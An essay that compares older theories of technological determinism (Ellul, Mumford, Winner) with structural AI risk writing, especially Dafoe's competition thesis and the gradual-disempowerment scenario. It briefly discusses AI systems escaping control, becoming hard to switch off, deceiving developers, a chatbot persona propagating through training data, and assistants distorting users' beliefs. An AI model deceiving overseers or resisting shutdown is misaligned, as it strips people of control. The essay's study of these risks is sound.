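Events in Japan before 1603 suggest that competition mattered more than guns did. *Guns and Government* (Morillo 1995) used Japan to test the theory that firearms created large armies and strong states in Europe. In Europe, guns and governments developed together over centuries, so it is hard to tell which came first, whereas guns arrived in Japan already developed, in 1543. If guns were the cause, larger armies and stronger states should appear there after that date, and probably well after, since for decades few armies had many guns.

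Morillo found that the changes had started earlier. Regional lords fighting for survival had already surveyed land, written law codes, and recruited villagers as foot soldiers in place of expensive mounted warriors. One lord, Asakura Toshikage, who died in 1481, is said to have advised that the price of one famous sword, 10,000 cash, would buy 100 spears. Armies grew from between 1,000 and 5,000 men in the war of 1467–77 to 10,000 or more by the mid-sixteenth century. Most of the figures for these larger armies date from the 1550s, after guns had arrived, but muskets were still rare in 1560, so they can't explain much of the growth.

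This supports the part of Dafoe's theory about competition and weakens any version in which machines cause the change. Competition among the lords favoured tax surveys and cheap spears before it favoured guns.

When Perry arrived, Japanese leaders knew that Britain had defeated China in 1842. In 1863 and 1864 Western warships bombarded Satsuma and Chōshū, two powerful domains that had fired on foreigners or refused their demands. Both then bought modern rifles and ships, and in 1868 they led the overthrow of the shogunate. The new government abolished the domains in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873, and defeated Russia in 1905. Some of the men who had wanted to expel the foreigners later ran a thorough programme of copying them. But they kept an emperor and strengthened his position, which suggests that competition left them more choice about their constitution than about their weapons.

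### The British grid

The pressure on British electricity supply was weaker and took longer to work. Just before the First World War, London had about 65 electricity companies and municipal suppliers, 70 power stations and ten different frequencies. A lamp or motor that worked on one side of a street might not work on the other. Engineers knew that large interconnected systems were cheaper, as Chicago and Berlin had already demonstrated. Parliament and the local councils valued local control and had passed laws to protect it, and Hughes attributed the difference to this rather than to British incompetence.

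The war made this arrangement expensive, because munitions factories needed far more power. In 1917 a government committee recommended replacing some 600 separate suppliers with about sixteen large districts, partly so that British industry could compete after the war. A 1919 law relied on suppliers to cooperate voluntarily, and few did. In 1926 Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board, which built a national high-voltage network that ran at a single frequency and had most of it working by 1933.

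The sequence is roughly what Dafoe's theory predicts. Britain chose a fragmented system for political reasons, other countries gained an advantage from connected ones, and Britain eventually copied them. The delay is also consistent with the theory, because losing some exports to expensive electricity puts less pressure on a country to change than the risk of losing its independence through bad artillery.

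But the evidence is weaker than in the Japanese case. Most people would want cheaper electricity whether or not their country had foreign rivals, so the British might have built the grid without any. To prove that competition was responsible, a historian would have to show that pressure from abroad changed votes that the prospect of lower bills had not. The 1917 committee's concern with post-war trade is weak evidence of this.

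Foreign competition also did not determine who would own the power system. The new board was a public body, but it bought its power from stations owned by companies and councils. This arrangement differed from both the later French state company and the mostly private American networks.

### Where selection is weak

The theory applies only where losing has consequences. A factory without competitors or a state with weak neighbours can keep an inefficient method for a very long time. Most of what people do at home also escapes the pressure, because badly designed kitchens do not expose a country to conquest. Even where competition exists, an advantage of 1 per cent a year takes centuries to prevail, and taste, law or accident can decide the outcome before then. This leaves many cases for constructivists to explain, and the bicycle, which they chose as an example, is a good one.

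Isolation also protects a society, as it protected Japan, but not always for as long as its members would like. The shoguns could keep foreigners out while the trip was long and few foreign governments thought it worth making. By 1853 steamships had made the Pacific easier to cross, and American whalers and merchants wanted ports in Japan. Japan's policy was the same as before, but foreign technology had made it harder to maintain.

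Competitors can also agree not to use a technology, as long as they can enforce the agreement, as happened in bicycle racing. In 1933 a French rider, Francis Faure, broke the record for the distance covered in an hour on a recumbent, a low bicycle that the rider pedals while leaning back. He was not among the leading racers of his day, so much of the credit belonged to the machine. The next year the sport's governing body ruled that recumbents did not count as racing bicycles. Because it could refuse to recognize anyone who rode one, racers have used the slower upright design ever since.

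States have no organization above them that can disqualify a competitor. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. In 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would withdraw. No higher authority could make it stay, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

The timing of an agreement also matters, because cancelling an advantage stops the adopters' share from growing but doesn't reverse their earlier gains. In the illustration above, a rule that cancelled the adopters' 5 per cent advantage after 50 years would leave them with about 10 per cent of all resources. After 100 years, it would leave them with 57 per cent, and they might by then be powerful enough to reject it.

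Finally, competition can't select between designs that work equally well. Electricity at 50 cycles a second is about as useful as electricity at 60, and countries differ in which they use. Japan uses both because in the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 and Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. Momentum has preserved the difference through more than a century of economic competition, since converting either half of the country would mean replacing a great deal of equipment. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami shut down many power stations in the east. The west had spare electricity, but the converters between the two halves could carry only about one gigawatt, roughly the output of a single large reactor, and parts of the Tokyo region had rolling blackouts.

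## Which of these mechanisms structural AI risk writing uses

Allan Dafoe studied technological determinism before he worked on AI, and he is the clearest link between the two subjects. He published a paper on determinism in 2015, and in 2019 he and Remco Zwetsloot described a structural perspective on AI risk. In 2025, as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, he discussed his earlier work in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, and named Winner, Mumford and Ellul as predecessors.

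Dafoe started his doctorate at Cornell hoping to explain long-run patterns in history. The department was a centre of social constructivism, and people there told him that determinism was a straw man. In the interview, he compared determinists to someone who has noticed that the tides follow the moon but can't say why. He said experts on wind and waves shouldn't dismiss the pattern, though it still needs a causal explanation. He proposed military-economic adaptationism to explain the patterns in history.

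### What makes a risk structural

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that most people divided the dangers of AI into misuse, in which somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system does something its makers didn't intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises from the incentives and relations among the people and organizations involved. Changing any one party's behaviour would barely change such a risk. After an avalanche, they wrote, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

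AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if every AI system worked as intended. If AI helped one nuclear power track another's missile submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis.

Existing pressures also affect how people build AI. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, while the new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the project. More careful engineers would have faced the same pressure. The crash is an imperfect example, however, because the safety driver was watching a video on her phone, and an attentive driver could probably have prevented it.

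Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which limits structural risks to harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (how well its goals match what its developers intended) or one system's safety controls. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment because addressing structural risks often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily supply. Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) draws the boundary less sharply and treats misuse and accidents as partly the result of structural causes and harmful feedback loops.

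### Who cites whom

The three older theorists hardly appear in this literature. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article doesn't mention them. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later explanation of the concept, acknowledges that most of its points come directly from Zwetsloot and Dafoe. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, begins its history of the subject with the novelist Samuel Butler and the playwright Karel Čapek, then moves to the computer scientists Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener.

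*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed argument about structural risk. It cites Dafoe's 2015 paper on how competition constrains societies in the long run, but it doesn't cite Ellul, Mumford or Winner, so its documented connection to them is through Dafoe.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the railway timetables of 1914, which some historians think pushed Europe's governments into war. Winner had used the same railways in his story about the Kaiser. The shared example is not evidence that he influenced them, because the historian A. J. P. Taylor had made the argument famous in 1969 and political scientists have repeated it ever since.

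Even Dafoe's link to the older theorists is loose. In the interview, he said they had attributed agency to technology, which Winner had explicitly denied doing. Dafoe seems to have shared their question of why history keeps producing patterns nobody chose, but to have looked elsewhere for the answer.

### How people could lose influence gradually

Most accounts of an AI catastrophe involve a sudden event, such as a powerful system escaping control. Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control of their civilization without one, through the following steps:

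1. People influence the economy, culture and the state in two ways. Explicit controls include voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Implicit influence comes from the fact that none of these systems can run without people's work and cooperation.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly every role.
3. Companies and governments that keep people in those roles lose ground to others that don't.
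4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to keep them educated, prosperous or content.
5. The explicit controls weaken too, because a strike by people whom nobody needs has little effect, and people with less income have less power as consumers.
6. Losses in one area spread to the others, as when companies that have grown rich from AI use their money to influence politics.
7. Eventually people can't command resources or affect outcomes, even if elections still take place.

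This can happen without any AI system being hostile, even if each one does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues thought the loss could be permanent, and might lead to human extinction if people could no longer afford land, energy and food.

Some structural AI risk writing points out that about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. The economy serves people reasonably well because people do most of the work and most of the buying. If AI did the work, less of the money would reach people.

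People could lose influence this way while getting richer. Suppose, using invented growth rates, that workers' income starts at 60 out of every 100 units and grows by 2 per cent a year, while all other income grows by 10 per cent. After 50 years, workers' income is 2.7 times what it was, but their share has fallen from 60 per cent to about 3 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues called this relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet their basic needs. However, workers' income isn't the same as human influence, since people may also own the companies and machines.

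A similar calculation applies to the state. Suppose a government gets £80 of every £100 of its revenue from people's work and spending. If a tenth of them stop working and buying in protest, it loses £8. If the profits of AI companies supply £90 of every £100, the same protest costs it only £1. Kulveit and colleagues compared this to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue and can often ignore their citizens. Norway is an exception, because it has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and remained a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, and many countries will also be democracies when they adopt AI.

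Governments also rely on people to enforce their orders. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a dictator has to keep most of them loyal. An automated force would remove this limit on government power.

Kulveit and colleagues' less familiar argument, about culture, treats ideas and customs as things that spread by being copied. Until now every copy has needed a human host, so a movement that ruined its followers would eventually run out of them. AI systems can now write, recommend and learn from cultural material themselves. For example, in early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A short prompt could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, and people did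 most of the copying, but the character survived partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

Using one of the three systems to repair another can backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can keep buying what they need. But they then depend on the government for that income at a time when it no longer needs them.

### The mechanisms compared

The table compares two works on AI with five mechanisms from the older debate. "Reused" means the same causal steps appear in the later work, whether or not they were borrowed from the older debate.

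| Mechanism | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency selection (Ellul) | **Changed.** A faster weapon is attractive mainly because an enemy may have one. | **Changed.** AI costs less than human staff, but rivals supply most of the penalty for refusing it. |
| Competition (Dafoe) | **Reused.** Commercial and military rivalry pushes careful people into taking risks. | **Reused.** Companies and states that keep people in charge fall behind. |
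| Refitted ends (Winner) | **Absent.** People keep their goals but make risky choices under pressure. | **Changed.** AI helps to shape what people want, but the economy no longer needs them as workers. |
| Systems that shape their regulators (Winner) | **Absent.** Regulators mostly lack money and expertise. | **Reused.** Companies that profit from AI lobby against limits on it. |
| Loss of comprehension (Winner) | **Changed.** Rival states misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. | **Changed.** People can't follow decisions that AI systems make. |

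Competition is the only mechanism that both works reuse unchanged, as one would expect if Dafoe is the link. It's also the best supported of the five, although the evidence comes mostly from wars and markets, and much of what governments do involves neither. A tax office, for instance, has no rival that will take over its work if it keeps its human staff.

For cases like the tax office, Kulveit and colleagues listed administrative efficiency as a separate incentive, since software works around the clock and may eventually cost less than officials. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats this incentive as the main cause. It argues that institutions come to see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and rationally "optimize it away". This is Ellul's automatism applied to the decision-makers themselves, and it has the same weakness,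 which is that someone has to choose how efficiency is measured. If an official takes 40 minutes to decide a benefits claim and a program takes two seconds, the program is far more efficient by time per claim, but the office could have chosen to count wrongful refusals as well.

Kulveit and colleagues' account of regulation is close to the second of Winner's five patterns, in which a system controls the bodies that regulate it. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. But an AI system could become hard to regulate without any lobbying. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organization may keep the legal right and physical ability to switch a system off, yet find it increasingly difficult to do so because it has no workable alternative. This fits Winner's concept of the technological imperative. The outcome isn't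 inevitable, since an organization can keep a fallback system and staff who still know how to do the work.

Winner described a loss of comprehension in which each specialist understood a small part of a system and nobody understood the whole. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, AI systems may understand the whole well enough, but financial markets move too fast for people to follow and laws become too complicated to read without AI. Officials may need another AI system to help them check an AI system's decision. This resembles Winner's concealed complexity, except that something other than a person might be able to understand the intermediate steps.

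### Replaced or adapted

Nearly everyone works in the systems that Mumford, Ellul and Winner described. Gangs haul stone in Mumford's account, engineers calculate costs in Ellul's, and clerks keep the system running in Winner's. All three worried about what such work does to people, while Kulveit and colleagues worried about what happens when nobody needs the workers.

The contrast is less clear than this suggests. Heystee points out that Ellul also expected people's part in technical operations to shrink, and gives factory workers, airline pilots and statisticians as examples. In Ellul's account, the normal aim is to replace people, and they adjust to the machine only where nobody can find a way to remove them. Mumford also noticed that automation made the megamachine less dependent on people who might disobey.

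The more important difference is that machines could make people's cooperation unnecessary. In the earlier example, a king with 10,000 workers stayed in power only because each worker expected the others to obey. If machines did the hauling and the guarding, all 10,000 could stop believing in the king and refuse to work, and the building would continue. Mumford's idea that an authoritarian system collapses when people withdraw their consent would then be false, although it was at least partly true of every earlier system.

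People may adapt before they are replaced. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win because they work faster, and the people in them mostly approve what the assistant suggests, important work could stop reflecting human values while humans are still doing it. Two of the paper's authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

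Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, using a tool that summarizes conversations without showing them to researchers. They searched for cases in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements for the user or take over personal decisions. In one pattern, users asked for word-for-word romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted sending such messages, and the phrase "it wasn't me" recurred.

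Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But on a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 100,000 cases. Users also gave a thumbs-up to moderate and severe cases more often than to the average conversation, which is worrying because companies use such ratings to train their models.

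The study is evidence that people sometimes hand over decisions they would rather have made themselves, but it doesn't test gradual disempowerment, which concerns whole institutions. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that handing over a task can be harmless. A sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but can still go where she wants.

### Twice as much code

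Programming might be one of the first occupations where refitted ends appear, because AI makes code much cheaper to produce and managers can easily count it. Suppose a company orders its developers to double their output with AI and measures output in pull requests (proposed code changes). Within a year, they go from 1,000 pull requests to 2,000.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Suppose the company also goes from 10 releases a year to only 12, and the number of customers using its products doesn't grow. Each release now involves about 167 pull requests instead of 100.

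Winner might have said that this company was starting to value code because it could now produce so much of it. Such figures would fit that description, but they would also fit more ordinary explanations, such as larger releases, or testing and review that hadn't sped up as much as writing. The figures alone wouldn't show that anyone's goals had changed. Better evidence would be managers raising the target for pull requests even after learning that customers had gained nothing from the extra code.

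Figures like these would be even weaker evidence of whether programmers had lost power. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* sensibly argues that people who use AI to write all their code aren't necessarily disempowered, since the AI may be doing valuable work for them. To find out, researchers would have to ask who decides what the software is for, and whether that has changed.

### Whether control is already gone

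A follower of Ellul could object to writers on AI risk that people have already lost control of technology. Heystee makes this argument against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group. Both warn that a future AI system might escape human control. Heystee replies that society already pursues efficiency instead of ends that people have freely chosen, and that nobody has an obvious way to change this. Heystee calls technology "out-of-control" but not "rogue", because rogue machines would frustrate people's wishes, whereas technical society trains people to want what it supplies.

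On this view, Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety make three mistakes. They look for a particular dangerous machine, when the pursuit of efficiency is everywhere and can't be switched off. They assume that developers can choose the good parts of AI and leave out the bad. And they place the loss of control in the future, which implies that people are in control now. Heystee doesn't dismiss the danger from superintelligence and is willing to defer to experts on how likely it is.

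Kulveit and colleagues avoid the first mistake, because their scenario doesn't need a rogue machine. They are more exposed to the complaint about the present. They start from the claim that today's economies, cultures and states are "fairly aligned" with people, meaning that these systems broadly provide what people want. If the same systems have shaped what people want, then people's satisfaction is poor evidence that they are in control. Kulveit and colleagues concede in a footnote that culture shapes preferences, but think one can still study how different cultures affect human welfare. That is true, since an observer can measure hunger and disease without asking what people want. But it replaces wants with welfare as the standard, and people can be healthy and well fed without being in control.

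Heystee's reply has the opposite problem, because it leaves little room for things to get worse. If society had already lost control completely, it would be hard to explain how San Francisco's residents stopped seven freeways or how a French minister stopped the building of large housing estates. If society has lost control only partly, people still have something to lose, and Kulveit and colleagues can restate their first step more modestly. They can say that people have some influence over institutions, that part of this influence depends on those institutions needing them, and that AI could remove that part.

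### Conflict and resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes nearly the reverse complaint, that accounts of gradual disempowerment are too deterministic. He thinks they show society sliding towards disaster without resisting, and include only feedback that makes matters worse.

Jedlička has many historical examples of people resisting new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and won rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects AI to produce larger conflicts, perhaps between people whose income depends on it and people who have lost their jobs to it. He also thinks that fear of a technological breakthrough could disrupt society before the breakthrough happens, and might even prevent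 it. He calls this disruption a "social singularity".

His criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues did describe feedback that protects people, including strikes, elections, mutinies and the collapse of movements that harm their own followers, but they argued that AI would weaken these protections. The Hollywood strike supports their argument as much as Jedlička's, because the writers won while the studios still needed writers. Jedlička also admits that the machine-breakers mostly had little lasting effect.

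Even so, he has found a real gap. In the scenario, people lose their leverage over years or decades, and for much of that time they still have enough to act. Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance would be difficult once institutions no longer need people, but say much less about why people wouldn't resist earlier. Their best answer is that rising incomes might hide the problem. This resembles Mumford's bribe, and it would work less well on people who had already lost their jobs.

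Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. He borrows the military historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. In his interview, Dafoe had answered this image by saying that competition "forces us through". Which of them is right depends on how large an advantage the technology gives. A country could keep people in charge of its hospitals for a very long time if this cost 1 per cent of its income. But it might not survive its first war if keeping people in charge of air defence made its missiles take a minute longer to launch.

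### Who would be in charge

Other critics accept that people could lose influence but dispute who would gain it, or whether the loss would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats an extreme concentration of power as about ten times more likely than such scenarios. Mumford's two descriptions of the megamachine also differed over who held power. In one, a president gave the orders, and in the other, authority had passed to the system itself.

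Which outcome is more likely depends partly on competition. A ruler with no rivals can overrule his AI advisers and at worst waste some resources. If he has rivals who follow their own advisers' better judgement, each mistake puts him at a disadvantage, and he may end up approving whatever the machines recommend. A human tyrant is therefore more likely in a world with one dominant power, while competition between several evenly matched powers makes it more likely that nobody is in charge. Kulveit and colleagues mostly described a world of evenly matched powers.

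*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, since people are often selfish and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. This is plausible because people already rely on doctors and pilots whom they don't direct, but they can also get a second opinion or change airlines. Delegating to AI would be similarly safe only if people could still take the decision back when the results were bad.

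The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) expects politics to supply this protection, since people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. Pensioners show that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. They do little paid work and live partly on public money, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to offend them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and human soldiers and officials enforce the laws that protect them. Votes would be much less certain to protect people if hardly anyone worked and machines enforced the laws.

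It would also be hard to tell when votes had stopped having an effect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control might go unnoticed until people had given up their authority, and calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggested measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of laws. The first would rise whether companies were using AI to serve people better or to do without them. How often governments change course after losing a vote, a strike or a court case would be a more direct measure of whether people can still influence them.

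## What each account says could restore control

The remedies differ across the four accounts because each has to address a different cause of lost control. Ellul wanted people to change how they think about power, Mumford wanted them to withdraw from the technological system, and Winner wanted them to switch technologies off and observe the effects. If Dafoe is right about competition, none of these remedies will work for long while rivals carry on as before.

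### Refusing to use power

Ellul learned a great deal from Marx, but he didn't think taking factories from their owners would restore control. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, a book of interviews first published in 1981, he accepted that capitalism still existed but held that power now lay in technique rather than capital, so new owners would do the same calculations and buy the same machines (Ellul, 2004).

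Ellul thought people first had to become aware of what they were doing. They treat technique as sacred, he argued, and this reverence gives it more power over them. If they saw it as a collection of useful methods, they could reject some of those methods. He called this an ethics of non-power, in which people choose not to do something they are able to do. Non-power differs from weakness, since a country can decide against building a dam only if it is able to build one.

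Ellul wanted people to stop concluding "we must use it" from "this method measures best", a step on which automatism depends. *The future (and the now) according to Jacques Ellul* (2012) argues that he was less fatalistic than his critics claim, and that he asked people for self-criticism, humility and the courage to be free. It is hard to see how a government would put this into practice. Ellul's hope was also religious, because he believed that Christ's death and resurrection had already defeated the powers that rule societies, but people can practise restraint without sharing that belief.

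In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms. Nobody is known to have broken the pause. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Biologists had the power to go ahead and chose not to use it, but the pause lasted only months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and none of them faced ruin for waiting.

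### Walking out

Mumford ended *The Pentagon of Power* by comparing modern society to a prison whose gates will open as soon as people decide to leave. He recommended quiet acts of withdrawal and abstention, which would deprive the megamachine of the consent it depends on.

Around 1157 BC, the craftsmen who cut the royal tombs near Thebes, in Egypt, stopped work and sat down behind a temple because they had not received their grain. Officials found some for them. The strike supports Mumford's view that even a pharaoh needed cooperation. But the men wanted the rations they had been promised, and they went back to cutting tombs when they got them.

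Leaving technological systems altogether is much harder. Winner thought the counterculture of the late 1960s had failed because its members changed their clothes, music and drugs but left every practical network intact. He noted that managers began to wear bell-bottoms and medallions too. He also doubted that people could return to small-scale crafts, as Mumford hoped, because the world that had supported those crafts was gone.

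The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have come closer than most to controlling their use of technology. Around 1910, those in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones in the home, partly because they feared that calls would replace visits. They later allowed shared telephones in outbuildings. The Amish population has been doubling about every twenty years, so the penalty for refusing technology has not destroyed them. A household that refused alone would be cut off from its friends, but an Amish household's friends have mostly refused too. But the Amish also refuse military service, so they rely on the protection of a country whose army uses nearly everything they reject. A whole state could live this way only if another state defended it.

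### Switching things off to find out what they do

Winner thought people didn't yet know enough about their technical systems to design better ones, so he proposed "epistemological Luddism", in which people take a system apart, or disconnect it for a while, to learn what it does. He ruled out smashing machines and anything that would put lives at risk. He had some respect for the original Luddites, who in his account asked whether a new machine improved the product and whether it improved the work.

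Winner suggested that a group could agree to give up cars, television or the telephone for a time. Its members would note what they missed, as a doctor might record an addict's withdrawal symptoms, and then decide whether to take the device back and on what terms. People who wanted to reform a school or a factory could disconnect one important link and study the confusion that followed. Winner thought the best experiments were those in which people simply left a failing system unrepaired.

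This remedy is meant to counter ignorance and reverse adaptation. If a need disappears after six weeks without the device, the need was probably a habit.

Two disruptions have since tested the idea. In February 2014, a strike closed many London Underground stations for two days. The economists Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems found that about one commuter in twenty kept to a new route afterwards. These commuters had not known that they would prefer it to their usual route. In 1986, San Francisco voters refused to tear down the waterfront Embarcadero Freeway. An earthquake damaged the freeway in 1989, and while it was closed the city found it could manage without it. Demolition began in 1991, over the objections of Chinatown merchants who had lost customers.

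A short trial of going without a technology can also mislead. Someone who gives up her car for a month may conclude that she needs one because the shops are still on the edge of town, when a nearer shop would meet the same need. And nobody can safely switch off the systems people depend on most, such as a hospital's electricity supply.

Winner also proposed treating technology as legislation. A road network or a payroll system determines what people can do for decades, much as a law does, so he thought the people it affects should help to design it. This would stop a few people from making choices that bind everyone else, as happened when the University of California developed its tomato harvester without involving the farmworkers. He suggested that technologies should be easy to alter and understandable to non-experts, and that people should prefer designs that leave them less dependent.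 He offered these rules without much confidence, because other technologies are already in place and nobody has a tested method for replacing them.

Denmark tried something like this in 1987, when the Danish Board of Technology asked a panel of ordinary citizens to question experts on gene technology and write a report. Parliament then excluded the genetic engineering of animals from a research programme it was funding. The citizens' influence on funding fell well short of designing a technology, but it came before the technology was in place.

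### Binding the rivals

If competition is the cause, people can fully understand a technology, dislike it, and still be unable to give it up. President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons did not bind the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly built up an enormous programme. A country can still give up a technology alone when it adds little to what the country keeps, as biological weapons added little to the United States' nuclear arsenal.

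Otherwise the remedy has to change what rivals gain by going ahead. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, barred its members from trading those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Many agreements benefit even countries that refuse to join, but staying out of this one meant losing customers. Manufacturers also had substitutes within reach, which made the agreement much easier to accept.

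In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe argued that coordination between countries might matter more than solving alignment. Countries that could coordinate could confine AI to safe uses even if developers had solved only 90 per cent of the alignment problem. If developers had solved all of it but the great powers were still in conflict, each power would have an aligned system to use against the others. Dafoe also hoped that AI could help people reach agreements. For example, two negotiators might each put an AI delegate into a sealed environment that released only the final terms, so that neither side had to reveal its secrets. Both sides would first have to agree that the environment was sealed.

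### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

People can also try to develop a protective technology before the danger arrives, an approach Dafoe and others call differential technological development. His example is the seat belt, which engineers could have invented before the car. Other examples are a vaccine developed before an epidemic and a clean source of energy that becomes cheap enough to replace a dirty one. This remedy changes the options available to competitors without ending the competition between them.

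Dafoe thinks the idea is important but doubts how often it can work. Someone has to find two feasible paths, and anyone who could reliably identify even the next feasible step could build a very good business on it. They then have to predict where each path leads, including the later inventions it makes possible. Extra effort may also just replace work that companies would have done anyway. Researchers worried about safety helped develop a method of training AI models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Companies needed this method to make their assistants useful, so Dafoe suggests it might have arrived about two years later without those researchers. He still considers safety research a very good bet, and recommends concentrating on problems that the market won't solve in time, such as AI systems that deceive their developers.

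The best evidence that the order can be changed is renewable energy, Drago's main example in *Technocalvinism*. Governments and investors supported wind and solar power long before either could compete with coal. Drago says renewables produce close to half of all electricity. The worldwide share is lower, about a third, but that is still a very large change.

Solar panels have become roughly a fifth cheaper each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, a technology that starts out five times as expensive as its rival matches its rival's price after a little over seven doublings, when total production has grown about 150-fold. No single company would pay for all that production, because its competitors would get cheap panels too. Once governments had paid for much of it, competition, which had held solar power back, began to spread it.

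Solar power also avoided most of Dafoe's difficulties. People could see both paths, they could predict the main difference between them, and the market was moving too slowly. Few choices are that clear. Subsidies also don't always make things cheaper, and nuclear reactors became more expensive in several countries as those countries built more.

### Leaving it to institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think ordinary institutions can do much to keep AI under human control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, rejects technological determinism. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which had large effects but took decades to have them, and argues that people can stay in control of AI without drastic measures.

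Their strongest example is self-driving cars. Cruise expanded aggressively, had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, and lost its licence. Waymo was more cautious and now leads the industry. The two companies were racing, but a regulator could take either off the road, so carelessness became a disadvantage in the race.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond, partly because it is much harder to trace a harm to an algorithm than an injury to a car. Winner's account of drift would also predict this outcome.

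They are less worried about races between countries, because a country that neglects safety suffers most of the resulting accidents itself. They point out that there was a nuclear arms race but no similar race in nuclear power. But their argument leaves out military AI, where Dafoe's theory is strongest. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, since regulators have authority over companies but not over rival armies.

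Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI, because it relies on a single barrier. They prefer resilience, which spreads defences across society, for example by strengthening computer security and screening orders for dangerous biological materials. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that governments that neglect resilience may later be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

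All this depends on institutions having time to react. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start does not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Programming already counts against the view that change will be slow. In spring 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. Nine months later, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing almost all their coding to AI.

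### Whether the path is already fixed

Some AI developers think nobody can change the direction of technology. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop.

People often invent the same thing independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the process that now produces the world's aluminium. This is good evidence that neither man was indispensable, but it doesn't show that a society couldn't have restricted aluminium if it had wanted to.

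They also argue that isolated societies converge. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and professional armies. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. A lack of suitable animals may be part of the reason, though people can push handcarts. Either way, societies that know about the same device don't always use it.

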